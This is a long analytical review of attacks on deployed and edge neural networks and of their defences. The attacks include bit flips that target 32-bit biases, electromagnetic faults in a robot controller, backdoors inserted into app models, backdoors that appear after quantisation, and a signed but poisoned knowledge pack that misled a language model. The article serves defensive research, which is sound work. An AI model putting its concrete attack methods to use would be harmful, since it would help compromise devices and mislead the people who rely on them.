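Networks quantised to eight bits usually keep their biases in 32 bits. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and then adds the bias, so the bias has to use the same fine scale as the products. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an attack based on these biases.

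Suppose the step is 0.01 for the weights and 0.02 for the inputs. The step for the bias is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the device stores a bias of 0.1 as 500. Flipping the bit worth 2²⁰ adds 1,048,576 steps, or about 210, to the bias. Flipping a bit in an eight-bit weight changes that weight by at most 1.28. The device adds the bias at every position in its channel, so the whole channel stays at its limit whatever the input image.

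The attacker needs to know the architecture, but not the weights or any images, because almost any high bit in a bias is a suitable target. Abumandour and colleagues first simulated the attack on six convolutional networks, assuming that every selected bit flips. When they spread 64 random flips over the whole model, median accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. When they confined random flips to the high-precision numbers, all six networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. Li and colleagues' earlier claim that random flips are too weak to count as an attack therefore holds only when the flips can land anywhere in the model.

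Accepting any high-precision bit also helps the attacker when vulnerable cells are rare. Suppose one cell in 100 million can flip and the attacker has examined one gigabyte of memory, or 262,144 blocks. The chance that some block has a vulnerable cell at one exact position is 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.3%. If the attacker can use any of 1,100 positions in the block, the expected number of matches is 2.9 and the chance of at least one is about 94%.

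In simulations of such memory, CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while three older attacks never did. One of these, the 2024 attack by Ghavami and colleagues, never lowered a network's accuracy by even a tenth. Few of the bits it selected were stored in vulnerable cells. Its earlier success on MobileNetV2 evidently depended on memory in which the right bits could be flipped.

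CoarseHammer also worked on a real desktop computer with up-to-date software and standard protection against Rowhammer. The table compares it with the other attacks. Its flip counts are averages and its final accuracies are medians.

| Attack | Network and images | What the attacker knew | Flips | Clean accuracy | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit search, tested by Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | All weights, some images | 10 | 69.8% to 0.18% | Simulated |
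| Ghavami and colleagues | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | Architecture, 80% of parameters | 20 | 69.8% to 8.1% | Desktop, DDR3 |
| Tol and colleagues, backdoor | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | All weights, 128 images | 10 | 91.8% to 89.0% | Desktop, DDR4 |
| Roy and colleagues, backdoor | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | All weights, vulnerable cells | 70–86 | 90.7% to 85.4% on average | Desktop, DDR4 |
| Roy and colleagues, backdoor | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | All weights, vulnerable cells | 201–434 | 93.6% to 91.4% on average | Desktop, DDR4 |
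| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Architecture, vulnerable cells | 11.7 | 95.9% to 9.3% | Desktop |
| Abumandour and colleagues | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Architecture, vulnerable cells | 9.7 | 96.1% to 21.6% | Desktop |
| Abumandour and colleagues | MobileNetV1, person detection | Architecture, vulnerable cells | 3.9 | 85.4% to 52.8% (chance is 50%) | Desktop |

None of these hardware tests used an edge device. Phones and small boards use related memory, and researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on mobile devices, but it is still unknown how often these attacks on vision models would work there.

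### Faults during a robot's start-up

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested the Jetson Orin Nano, a small edge computer often used in robots. They held a coil near the chip and used it to emit short electromagnetic pulses. A pulse induces brief voltages in the circuits and can corrupt data as it moves between memory and processor. The attacker needs physical access to the board but no account or program on it.

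The board controlled a robot arm with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Horvath and colleagues fired one pulse while the board was copying part of the model into memory. Of 163 start-ups, 1.2% crashed and 17% ended with corrupted weights.

The board encrypts its memory but doesn't check it for changes. If a pulse disturbs any part of a 16-byte block, the whole block decrypts to random bits. In one case, 16 weights, all smaller than 0.05, decrypted to values such as −7,756 and 3,672.

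Of the corrupted start-ups, 59% produced invalid numbers, which the robot's standard software detects and stops on. Another 33%, or about 6% of all start-ups, produced erratic plans that differed from the correct ones by 106 to 192 degrees in at least one joint. The arm kept receiving bad plans until someone reloaded the model. No fault caused a wrong movement that looked ordinary, so a simple check on the size of each planned step would probably have caught the dangerous faults.

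Horvath and colleagues had also simulated 4,000 faults in the same part of the model, each garbling one block. Of these, 47% gave invalid numbers and 35% gave erratic plans, fairly close to the hardware results. The simulation was less accurate for pulses fired while the model was running. The real pulses gave more invalid numbers than it predicted, and less than half as many plan changes of 100 degrees or more as it predicted. Each of these pulses spoiled only one plan, and the arm was back on course within about two seconds.

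### Checksums and protected references

A signature check on the stored file would miss all of these faults, so the device has to check the copy in memory while the model is in use. It can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short value that changes if any bit changes, and compare it with a reference in secure storage. Because hashing a whole model takes time, Horvath and colleagues suggest checking only critical layers or running the check while the device is idle. The device would then keep using corrupted weights until the next check.

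RADAR, the defence by Li and colleagues, uses a cheaper test that can run at every inference. It divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and reduces M to a two-bit signature:

first bit = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, second bit = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take a group with the weights 5, −12, 30 and 9. The sum is 32 and the signature is 00. If a flip turns 5 into −123, the sum becomes −96, both divisions round down to −1, and the signature becomes 11. Flipping a top bit always changes the sum by 128, so a single such flip always changes the second bit.

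Two flips can cancel each other out. If a second flip turns −12 into 116, the sum is 32 again and the signature returns to 00. RADAR makes this hard to arrange by building each group from scattered weights and using a secret key to decide which ones to add and which to subtract. The device keeps the reference signatures in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter.

For ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 96% of the chosen flips. The references took up 5.6 kilobytes with groups of 512 weights, and inference took 1.8% longer. Li and colleagues simulated both the flips and the processor rather than testing a real device.

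RADAR is weaker against an attacker who avoids the top bits, though such an attacker has to flip about 30 bits instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. A third signature bit would catch flips in the second-highest position. Tol and colleagues estimate that covering every bit would make ResNet-20 about 40% slower. Abumandour and colleagues point to a bigger gap. RADAR protects the eight-bit weights, but their attack changes the 32-bit biases. Biases make up such a small part of a model that a full hash of them should add little overhead.

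DeepDyve, another defence, runs a smaller second network alongside the main one and repeats the inference when the two disagree. Repeating the inference helps with faults that disappear immediately, but a flipped weight is still wrong the second time. After 20 simulated flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs but could not correct the predictions.

### Approximate repair

Once RADAR finds a suspect group, it sets all the group's weights to zero. In the example, this removes the −123 but also the intact −12, 30 and 9. The network usually loses less accuracy from the missing small weights than from the one huge error. The table shows accuracy after ten simulated flips.

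| Network and images | Before the attack | After ten flips | Repaired, smallest groups | Repaired, largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 81.1% (8 weights) | 61.3% (32 weights) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 0.18% | 66.3% (128 weights) | 60.7% (512 weights) |

*RADAR* reports in its abstract that ResNet-18's accuracy recovers from below 1% to above 69%, but its detailed results don't support this. The best recovered accuracy after ten bit flips is 66.3%, which requires about four times as much reference storage as the 5.6-kilobyte version, which reached 60.7%.

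Weight reconstruction, another approximate repair, spreads the effect of a changed weight over other weights so that the layer's output changes less. Tol and colleagues tested it, apparently in simulation, against a backdoor that used 95 flips in a ResNet-32. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, it lowered the attack success rate from 91.5% to 32.9%, with a clean accuracy of 91.0%. When the attacker designed the flips for the defended network, the success rate was 94.0% and clean accuracy was 89.5%.

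Further training isn't a dependable repair either. Abumandour and colleagues simulated networks that continued training for 50 passes through the data while an attacker flipped up to four bits per pass. Both networks regained some accuracy between flips, but average accuracy fell from about 95% to 16.4% for ResNet18 and from 96.1% to 24.6% for ResNet50.

An approximate repair produces new weights that perform roughly as well as the old ones on ordinary images. The new weights may still contain a backdoor, as with the 32.9% success rate above. They also don't match the reference hash, so the device can't use it to confirm the repair. An exact repair returns every bit to its earlier value, so the hash can confirm it.

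### Exact repair with error correction

Error-correcting codes store extra check bits that help locate an error. For three data bits, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, a code can record whether the two bits in each pair differ. The checks are 1 for a and b, 0 for a and c, and 1 for b and c. If b flips to 1, the two checks involving b fail and the third still holds, so the device identifies b as the wrong bit and flips it back.

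Every code can correct only a limited number of errors. If both a and b flip, for example, the check between them still passes and the two checks involving c fail. The device then flips c, which was correct, and all three bits are wrong.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, apply a much stronger code to the top bits of a network's most sensitive weights. They store the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights, so the model needs no extra memory. This slightly changes those weights when the developer prepares the model, and an exact repair restores that prepared version. A secret key determines which weights share a group, so an attacker cannot concentrate errors in one group.

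The strongest results are for language models, where each group holds the top four bits of 12 weights and the code can correct up to 12 errors per group. An attacker who flips only the top bit of each weight can cause at most 12 errors per group, so the code can always correct the attack in the protected layers. In one simulation, 1,174,405 such flips lowered the accuracy of a language model with eight billion weights to chance level on a multiple-choice test. The repair restored its weights exactly.

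The vision tests used a lighter code, which corrects up to four errors in each group of 24 weights and covers about 10% of the model. After 500 chosen flips, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was 10.1% accurate, and the repair restored it to 94.9%, compared with 95% originally. The repair depended on scattering the weights in each group. When neighbouring weights shared a group, the same 500 flips caused more than four errors in 22 groups, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

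The repaired ResNet-18 was only 1.5% accurate on ImageNet. The code had corrected every protected group, but the attack had also hit the unprotected 90% of the model. Rahaman and colleagues also focus on quantised weights, so a company would presumably have to protect the 32-bit biases separately.

An attacker can try to overload the code by flipping two bits in the same weight. On a small language model whose groups followed a public layout, the attacker needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did without protection. With secret grouping, even 1,300 errors were not enough, but an attacker who had the key could break groups again. All the faults in these tests were simulated. The circuit that Rahaman and colleagues designed to check weights as they load only raises an alarm and leaves the correction to software.

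### Corrupted memory and corrupted storage

Reloading the model is the simplest exact repair, and it restores both weights and biases, however many bits have changed. It works against the attacks above because they don't change the stored file. However, reloading interrupts the device's work. Li and colleagues recommend zeroing partly because fetching a clean copy takes time, so a device could zero the suspect weights first and reload when it can pause.

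The reload has to read from storage. Operating systems often keep recently used files in memory to save time, and the attack by Tol and colleagues flipped bits in this cached copy. The operating system had no record of the change, so it would have kept supplying the corrupted copy even to a program that reopened the file. A restart that clears the memory avoids this.

The attacker may attack during the reload, as in the robot experiment, so the device should check both the file beforehand and the weights after they reach memory. Roy and colleagues add that a reload destroys the evidence, since an inspector who loads the model from disk gets a clean copy. An operator who wants to investigate has to save the contents of memory before reloading.

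If the attacker has altered the stored file, for example by replacing the model file inside an app, reloading it won't restore the original weights, because the device reads the altered ones every time it starts. The owner needs a trusted copy from somewhere else, though this won't remove a malicious circuit built into the chip.

If a camera that keeps learning saves its weights after a bit has flipped in memory, it writes the error to storage, and every later restart reloads it. The camera should check its weights against a reference before each training session and save them only if the check succeeds. Training changes the weights, so the camera also has to make a new reference every time it saves.

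## What has been observed in deployed apps and devices

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulations or laboratories. Researchers have also extracted models from apps that people use, and security firms have investigated break-ins through camera systems. The app studies show that outsiders can alter deployed models, but they don't show that an attacker has done so.

### Backdoors in copies of real apps

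Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, added backdoors to finished models without retraining them. They converted each model file back into a graph of operations and inserted a small second network that looks for a trigger object. A few arithmetic operations then choose the output:

output = m × attacker's output + (1 − m) × original output

where m is 1 if the small network thinks the trigger is probably present and 0 if not. The attacker needs no training data from the developer.

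Thirty volunteers photographed three triggers (an alert icon on a phone screen, a face mask and a handwritten letter) indoors, outdoors and in portraits. The small network that looks for triggers detected 89.3% of the icons, 73.2% of the masks and 58.1% of the letters. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is for the icon alone and includes photographs without a trigger that the network correctly ignored. The backdoor lowered the accuracy of five standard networks by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and added less than two milliseconds of processing time per image on a desktop processor.

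Li and colleagues searched 43,507 Google Play apps and found 116 that contained TensorFlow models. They automatically put a backdoored model into each one.

| Result | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Ran normally with the backdoored model | 54 |
| Refused to run after repackaging | 34 |
| Model file could not be decoded | 18 |
| Model did not take colour images as input | 8 |
| Model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

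"Ran normally" means only that the app didn't crash. Li and colleagues describe the backdoor's effect in three apps. One classified a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "no stopping", one misidentified a person holding a handwritten sign as someone else, and one classified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. The 54 apps included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, but also several demonstration apps with few users. The attack failed on the smart-home camera apps in the sample, which are the most similar to the doorstep camera.

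The researchers also submitted the 54 altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged none of them. Antivirus programs mostly look for suspicious code, and this attack changes no code.

The 54 successes out of 116 can't be generalised to all AI apps, because the sample favoured popular apps and apps that turned up in searches for AI terms, and it required a recognisable model file inside the app. An app that encrypts its model or downloads it later could easily have been left out. But 28 of the 62 failures came from gaps in the prototype that Li and colleagues expect an attacker could fix. The only real defence was checks against repackaging, which might not stop an attacker who changes the model in storage or memory.

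*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* covers a later collection of 38,387 apps from Google Play and a Chinese app store. The researchers found 89 TensorFlow models in 66 of the apps. Forty of the models were image classifiers, and the researchers attacked the 11 whose purpose and labels they could determine, including models for recognising traffic signs, banknotes and pneumonia.

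Researchers rebuilt each model in a form that allows training, collected new images to match its labels, and retrained it with a backdoor. The trigger is a faint pattern that a neural network computes separately for each image. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on average, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 91.1%. On the same models, the DeepPayload method had an average success rate of 83.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.9%.

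An ordinary BadNets patch succeeded 95.3% of the time, almost as often as the faint pattern, so the main advantage of the new trigger is that people are less likely to see it. Clean accuracy rose on more than half of the models, possibly because the retraining adapted them to the kind of images the researchers had collected, so the accuracy figures may make the attack look better than it is. All these results come from testing extracted models on edited image files. They don't show that the altered models would work inside the apps, or that a camera would pick up the pattern from a real scene.

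### How many apps protect their models

Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, analysed 46,753 popular apps from the US and Chinese markets and identified 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. They found that 41% of these didn't protect their models. When they examined protected apps as they ran, they could still extract models from 66% of them. If that rate held for all the protected apps, an attacker could have obtained models from about 80% of the 1,468.

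These figures are at least five years old, and they measure protection against copying. Encryption can stop an attacker from reading a model, but the app also needs to check a signature or hash to detect that someone has replaced it. Researchers have also paid a lot of attention to copying. In a review of 71 papers about on-device inference, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the proposed defences address model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

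Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's server check whether a request comes from an unmodified copy of the app on a genuine device. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched 125,421 Android apps collected in April 2025 for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. About 90% contained neither, and the figure was 89.7% even among banking apps. Three quarters of the banking apps that referred to either service relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025.

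The study suggests that most developers would not learn from Google that someone was running a repackaged copy of their app. It doesn't show that 90% of apps would accept a tampered model, because many apps contain no model and some check their own signatures without Google's help. Play Integrity also might not detect a change to weights that the app had already loaded into memory.

### Whose copy the attacker alters

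In both backdoor studies, the researchers altered their own copies. Doing so can be enough for a real attack if the model is supposed to check the person who has the phone. The apps that Li and colleagues altered included an attendance checker, a parental-control app and an app that confirms whether a patient has taken a medicine. An employee, child or patient might have a reason to alter such an app and would already have the phone. Similarly, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, extracted the model that Android uses to detect sensitive images and showed how to bypass the detection.

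Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target another person's device by intercepting a model that an app downloads, or by getting the victim to install a malicious app that searches shared storage for model files. They did not test how often either method would work. Huang and colleagues consider attacks that rely on repackaging impractical and detectable once the app is on users' devices.

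Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that attackers have already exploited some of the risks in sharing models openly online. The risks they list include replacing a model with malware and training a model on poisoned data. A company that builds its camera classifier on a downloaded network is exposed to both. But malware hidden in a model file attacks the computer that opens it, and need not change how any model classifies images. Their general statement is therefore not evidence that someone has poisoned a vision model on an edge device, and none of the app studies above documents such a case.

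### Access that attackers already have

Many edge devices contain an AI accelerator, a chip that runs neural networks quickly. The operating system's restrictions on apps don't apply to these chips, so a malicious app may be able to make the accelerator do something the app itself is not allowed to do, which is called a confused deputy attack. *Speed Kills* (2026) reports that this attack was feasible on six of seven accelerators, from vendors including Google, NVIDIA and Rockchip. The New Indian Express attributes the work to researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

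The flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and puts over 100 million devices at risk. This figure does not measure how many devices attackers have broken into. If an attacker could use the accelerator to write to another app's memory, they might be able to change a model's weights without the bit flips used in the laboratory attacks. However, the finding concerns access to the device and does not show that a model has been poisoned.

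Attackers have also broken into the computers that manage cameras. Help Net Security's *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks* (2026) describes several intrusions that the security firm Huntress investigated in September and October 2026. The attackers used the camera software to start a program that gave them remote control, then installed malware that restarted at every login. Huntress could not identify the software with confidence, and it found no application logs, so it couldn't determine how the attackers got in. TechRadar's *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software* adds that Huntress counted only a "handful" of incidents and that the number of victims is unknown.

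In November, Huntress reported a larger series of break-ins through management software from GeoVision, a Taiwanese surveillance company. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* (2026), the attackers interfered with antivirus software and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The machines Huntress sampled ran an April 2024 version with three known flaws, each of which let an outsider run code without a password. The attackers' loader could have delivered other malware, but Huntress saw no evidence that they used their access for anything except mining.

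The reports describe no poisoned model in either series of intrusions. The attackers controlled Windows computers, which might have given them a route to the cameras, but the reports mention no change to any camera's software.

Other attackers have targeted the cameras themselves. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* describes attempts in the autumn of 2026 to exploit a five-year-old flaw in Hikvision cameras in Ukraine. The flaw can give an attacker full control of a camera, but the security firm GreyNoise could not confirm that any attempt succeeded. The article also mentions reports that Israel watched Iranian officials for years through hacked traffic cameras. Spies who want the footage have little reason to interfere with how a camera classifies it.

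An attacker with full control of a camera often has simpler options than altering its model. To hide one burglary, they could delete the recording or switch off alerts. A backdoor is more useful if the attacker wants the camera to keep failing to detect certain people while appearing to work normally for everyone else.

### The Swedish hospital project

Concern about gradient inversion has affected at least one real project, although no one carried out an attack. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project and concluded that the local models' weights might contain sensitive information. It considered gradient inversion difficult but thought one participant might be able to reconstruct another's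 private data. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result.

Privacy is weaker in a federation with only two participants. If the server averages their updates equally, each participant can double the average and subtract its own update to get the other's. For example, a hospital that sent 0.1 for some weight and sees an average change of 0.3 knows that the other sent 0.5. Secure aggregation could not prevent this. The hospital would still have to invert the other's update to recover a patient's data.

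The Swedish model used tables of patient data rather than images, so the case is not evidence about vision models. Valadi and colleagues say their largely negative results for current vision models may not apply to other kinds of data. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, so they have an interest in how regulators judge the risk.

They also report that the Swedish authorities' attitude has since shifted. Regulators increasingly present federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, if each project assesses its own privacy risks. A camera company planning a federation in Sweden today might therefore get a more favourable answer, but it would need evidence about its own model and training settings.

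### Why missing reports are weak evidence of safety

A lack of reported incidents is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed and reported them. Suppose that attackers secretly altered the models in 20 camera systems last year, and that each case had a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance of seeing no reports would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If such a year and a year with no attacks had seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing no reports would lower the probability that the attacks happened only from 50% to 45%. If each case instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million.

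The true chance is probably closer to the low figure, because few edge devices seem to check their weights against a reference and record the result. Investigators of the camera-software intrusions had no application logs, even though the attackers had installed conspicuous malware. The GeoVision attackers also tried to stop Windows security processes from starting, and an intruder with that much control could delete or falsify an integrity log.

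Attacks that people notice are also more likely to be reported. Cryptocurrency mining keeps a processor busy, whereas a backdoor can leave speed and ordinary predictions almost unchanged. If a doorstep camera misses one visitor, its owner will probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. Passive gradient inversion is even harder to detect because it changes nothing on the camera.

The lack of reports is somewhat better evidence that crude availability attacks haven't happened. If a poisoned update made thousands of cameras label everything "animal", customers would complain, although the company might blame a software fault and never look for an attacker.

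Surveys of the companies that operate these devices could reveal incidents that never became public. But a company that doesn't check its models can only answer that it has noticed nothing, so a useful survey would also have to cover what the company checks and how often.

Direct inspection would be more informative. If a company examined 3,000 randomly chosen cameras and found the released weights on all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one camera in 1,000 was running altered weights. The company would have to read the weights from both memory and storage, and could not rely on a hash reported by software that an attacker might control. Even then, it would almost certainly miss an attack on a single household.

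## What restoring a trusted copy guarantees and what it does not

Suppose an inspection finds altered weights on some doorstep cameras, and the company puts back a trusted copy. A camera turns an image x into a label in several steps:

label = D(N(P(x), W))

The camera computes the same function as it did with the trusted copy if the restored weights match that copy bit for bit and the rest of the system is intact. The rest of the system means the preprocessing (such as cropping and scaling), the network's sequence of operations, the rule that turns its scores into a label, and the chip. Every image then gets the same label as it did with the trusted copy, including images with a trigger. Accuracy on any fixed test set returns to its earlier value, and so does the success rate of any backdoor in the trusted copy.

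A model with correct weights can still give wrong outputs if another part of the system has changed. With the weights (0.5, −0.5), the two-pixel model outputs −0.3 for image A, (0.2, 0.8). If altered firmware swaps the two pixels before they reach the model, it outputs +0.3 with the same weights.

The restored model's outputs can differ slightly if the company restores the file to a different chip or uses a different software library. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between chips and libraries. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The differences in a real network are usually much smaller, and they change a label only when two classes have nearly equal scores.

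Restoring a trusted copy does not guarantee accuracy on current images. Suppose the model is right on 97% of daytime frames and 85% of night frames. On a test set with 10% night frames, it scores 95.8%. In winter, when half the frames are dark, the same model scores 91%. The old test set can confirm that the restoration worked, but recent images are needed to check whether the restored model is good enough now.

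### Hashes, signatures and checks at load time

Devices normally compare files by their hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. But a hash is little help if an attacker can replace both the model and the reference hash. To prevent this, the company signs the hash with a private key, and each camera checks the signature with the matching public key. The attacker then has to steal the private key or tamper with the camera's checking software.

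The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that the signer lists every file in the model with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. To verify the model, a device checks the signature, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list.

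The camera company should sign the list of labels, the network's structure and the preprocessing settings as well as the weights. If it signed only the weights, an attacker could swap "person" and "empty" in the list of labels and the check would still pass.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Quantisation produces a new file, which needs its own signature. A device should verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

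An attacker who steals a signing key can make malicious files look genuine. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative to long-lived keys, in which the training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a transparency log records the signing. An insider who signs an unauthorised model leaves an entry in the log, but someone at the company has to be watching for it.

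The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing a model does not inherently guarantee its performance or robustness. A company can add signed statements about the training data or test scores, and the signatures show who made them, but the statements may still be false or irrelevant. For example, a signed statement that a model scored 95.8% can be true even if the model has a backdoor.

### A valid signature on poisoned content

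*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested this limit in October 2026 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The test used text rather than images. A language model answered questions using a "knowledge pack", a signed collection of 950 passages and a search index.

They picked 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and wrote five false passages for each. They added the passages to the collection and signed the new pack with the publisher's real key. The device accepted the pack, and the number of correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the false answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

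The signature check had worked as intended, since the publisher had signed the pack. The attack changed the passages and not the model's weights, so the fall from 30 to 0 doesn't show how much damage a poisoned vision model would do. But a camera's signature check would also accept a poisoned weight file if its publisher had signed it.

### Choosing a version to restore

In an invented history of the doorstep model, each version continues training from the one before. A contractor slips poisoned images into the data for version 3, and the company discovers the backdoor after releasing version 5.

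| Version | New training images | Accuracy on current images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original collection | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | Night scenes | 93% | 1% |
| 3 | Snow scenes, some of them poisoned | 95% | 94% |
| 4 | New delivery vehicles | 96% | 95% |
| 5 | More animals | 97% | 95% |

All five files have valid signatures. Version 4 would pass every integrity check, but restoring it would bring the backdoor back. Restoring version 2 removes the backdoor, but version 2 is four percentage points less accurate than version 5, which means 40 more mistakes in every 1,000 frames. The company can regain some of that accuracy by training version 2 further on the later images, if it can remove the poisoned ones first. If it misses some, the training could plant the backdoor again, as the experiments on unlearning showed.

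If the company knows the trigger, it can measure the attack success rate of each version and see when the backdoor appeared. Otherwise it has to rely on records. Signed statements of which images went into which version would help, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists tracing a model's lineage after an incident as one use for such statements.

The records may not show for certain which version introduced the poison. Suppose investigators put a 70% probability on version 3, 20% on version 2, and 10% on version 1 or a downloaded network it was built on. Restoring version 2 then has a 30% chance of keeping the backdoor. Restoring version 1 lowers that chance to 10% but reduces accuracy by another three points. The lower risk is probably worth the lost accuracy for a camera that unlocks a door, and less so for one that counts foxes.

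### When rollback protection blocks the repair

An attacker may also try to reinstall an old version with a flaw that the company has since fixed, and that version's signature is still valid. In update tests on the Raspberry Pi, a check of only signatures and hashes accepted six of nine invalid packs, including an older version, an expired pack and a pack signed with a revoked key.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then tested a stricter check, which also required each new pack to have a higher sequence number than the installed one. It rejected all nine and took about 4.5 milliseconds, about as long as the simpler check. An early version of the stricter check had a bug that made it accept a pack signed with a revoked key if the pack's file list named the current key instead.

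A camera that rejects old versions would also refuse version 2 when the company tried to restore it. Attackers could try to exploit a switch that permits old versions, so it is safer to reissue the version 2 weights as version 6, with a new sequence number and signature. The weights stay identical bit for bit, and the company can ship them with current firmware so that old software flaws don't return. If the company has revoked the old signing key because someone stole it, the company has to sign the weights again anyway.

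Reissuing a trusted copy doesn't fix weaknesses in its weights. If attackers had learned to fool version 2 with a particular pattern, the same pattern could fool version 6, which is version 2 reissued.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

A company that keeps only the full-precision model as its trusted copy has to quantise it again during recovery, and that step can activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated this with the standard conversion tool of TensorFlow Lite, a framework for running models on phones and other small devices.

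In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested two such attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After quantisation to eight bits, the attacks had success rates of 97.5% and 98.2%. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* reproduced an attack of this kind on another set of small photographs, with a success rate above 90% at eight bits.

Scanning may miss a backdoor that quantisation activates, whether the scan is run on the full-precision model, where the backdoor isn't active yet, or on the quantised file. The five defences in *Quantization Blindspots* found ordinary backdoors in two of ten tests at full precision and in none of ten at eight bits, where the attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

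Yang and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. Let Q(W) be the quantised weights and δ = Q(W) − W the change that rounding makes. The company replaces W with

W′ = W − αδ

and quantises W′ instead. Take a step size of 0.01 and α = 1. A weight of 0.5351 rounds up to 0.54, so δ is 0.0049. The corrected weight is 0.5302, which rounds down to 0.53. A weight of 0.5310 becomes 0.5320 and rounds to 0.53 either way. The correction therefore reverses the rounding of weights near a midpoint and leaves the others alone, which would explain why it disrupts an attack that depends on rounding.

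On the ResNet-18, the repair cut the success rate of one attack from 98.2% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.4 percentage points. On a harder image set at four bits, no value of α met the stricter of two accuracy limits for one of the attacks, so that model stayed unrepaired. The procedure also selects the α with the lowest attack success rate, which can't be measured without the trigger, yet Yang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger. Such a defender would have to choose α by accuracy alone.

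The repair doesn't apply if the attacker controls the quantisation tool. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with clean models and tampered only with the tool's code. Their code creates a trigger, then rounds each weight up or down so that the trigger works and ordinary accuracy stays high. At eight bits on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on a small vision transformer, which kept 97.2% accuracy. On a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded only 35.1% of the time and accuracy fell by about three points.

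If an intruder has altered the conversion tool, the company could verify that a full-precision model is clean, convert it and put a new backdoor on every camera. Restoring an eight-bit file from before the intrusion avoids the conversion. The company can also check the tool's output for weights that moved by more than half a rounding step, which ordinary rounding doesn't cause unless a weight lies outside the range of the number format. However, some legitimate tools choose rounding directions to improve accuracy, which can also move weights by more than half a step, and the check can't distinguish these tools from an attack.

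### Transfer learning and backdoors in the architecture

Companies often build a classifier by transfer learning, taking a network that someone else trained and adapting it to a new task. They may replace only the last layer and keep most of the other weights fixed. A backdoor in those fixed weights can be present in version 1 and every later version, so the company has no clean version of its own to restore. Fine-tuning those weights doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, as the experiment with the T-shirt trigger showed.

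In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that any neural network has a counterpart of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes the counterpart, however long the new owner trains it.

An attacker can make a backdoor survive gradient descent by storing the weights redundantly. Suppose a network keeps three copies of a weight, all equal to 2, and uses their median. Changing any one copy slightly leaves the median at 2, so the gradient for each copy is zero. An owner would notice if the entire network could not be trained, so an attacker would more likely protect only the part that contains the backdoor. The theorem that the backdoor persists covers only gradient descent, and a random change to many weights at once could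 break the protection.

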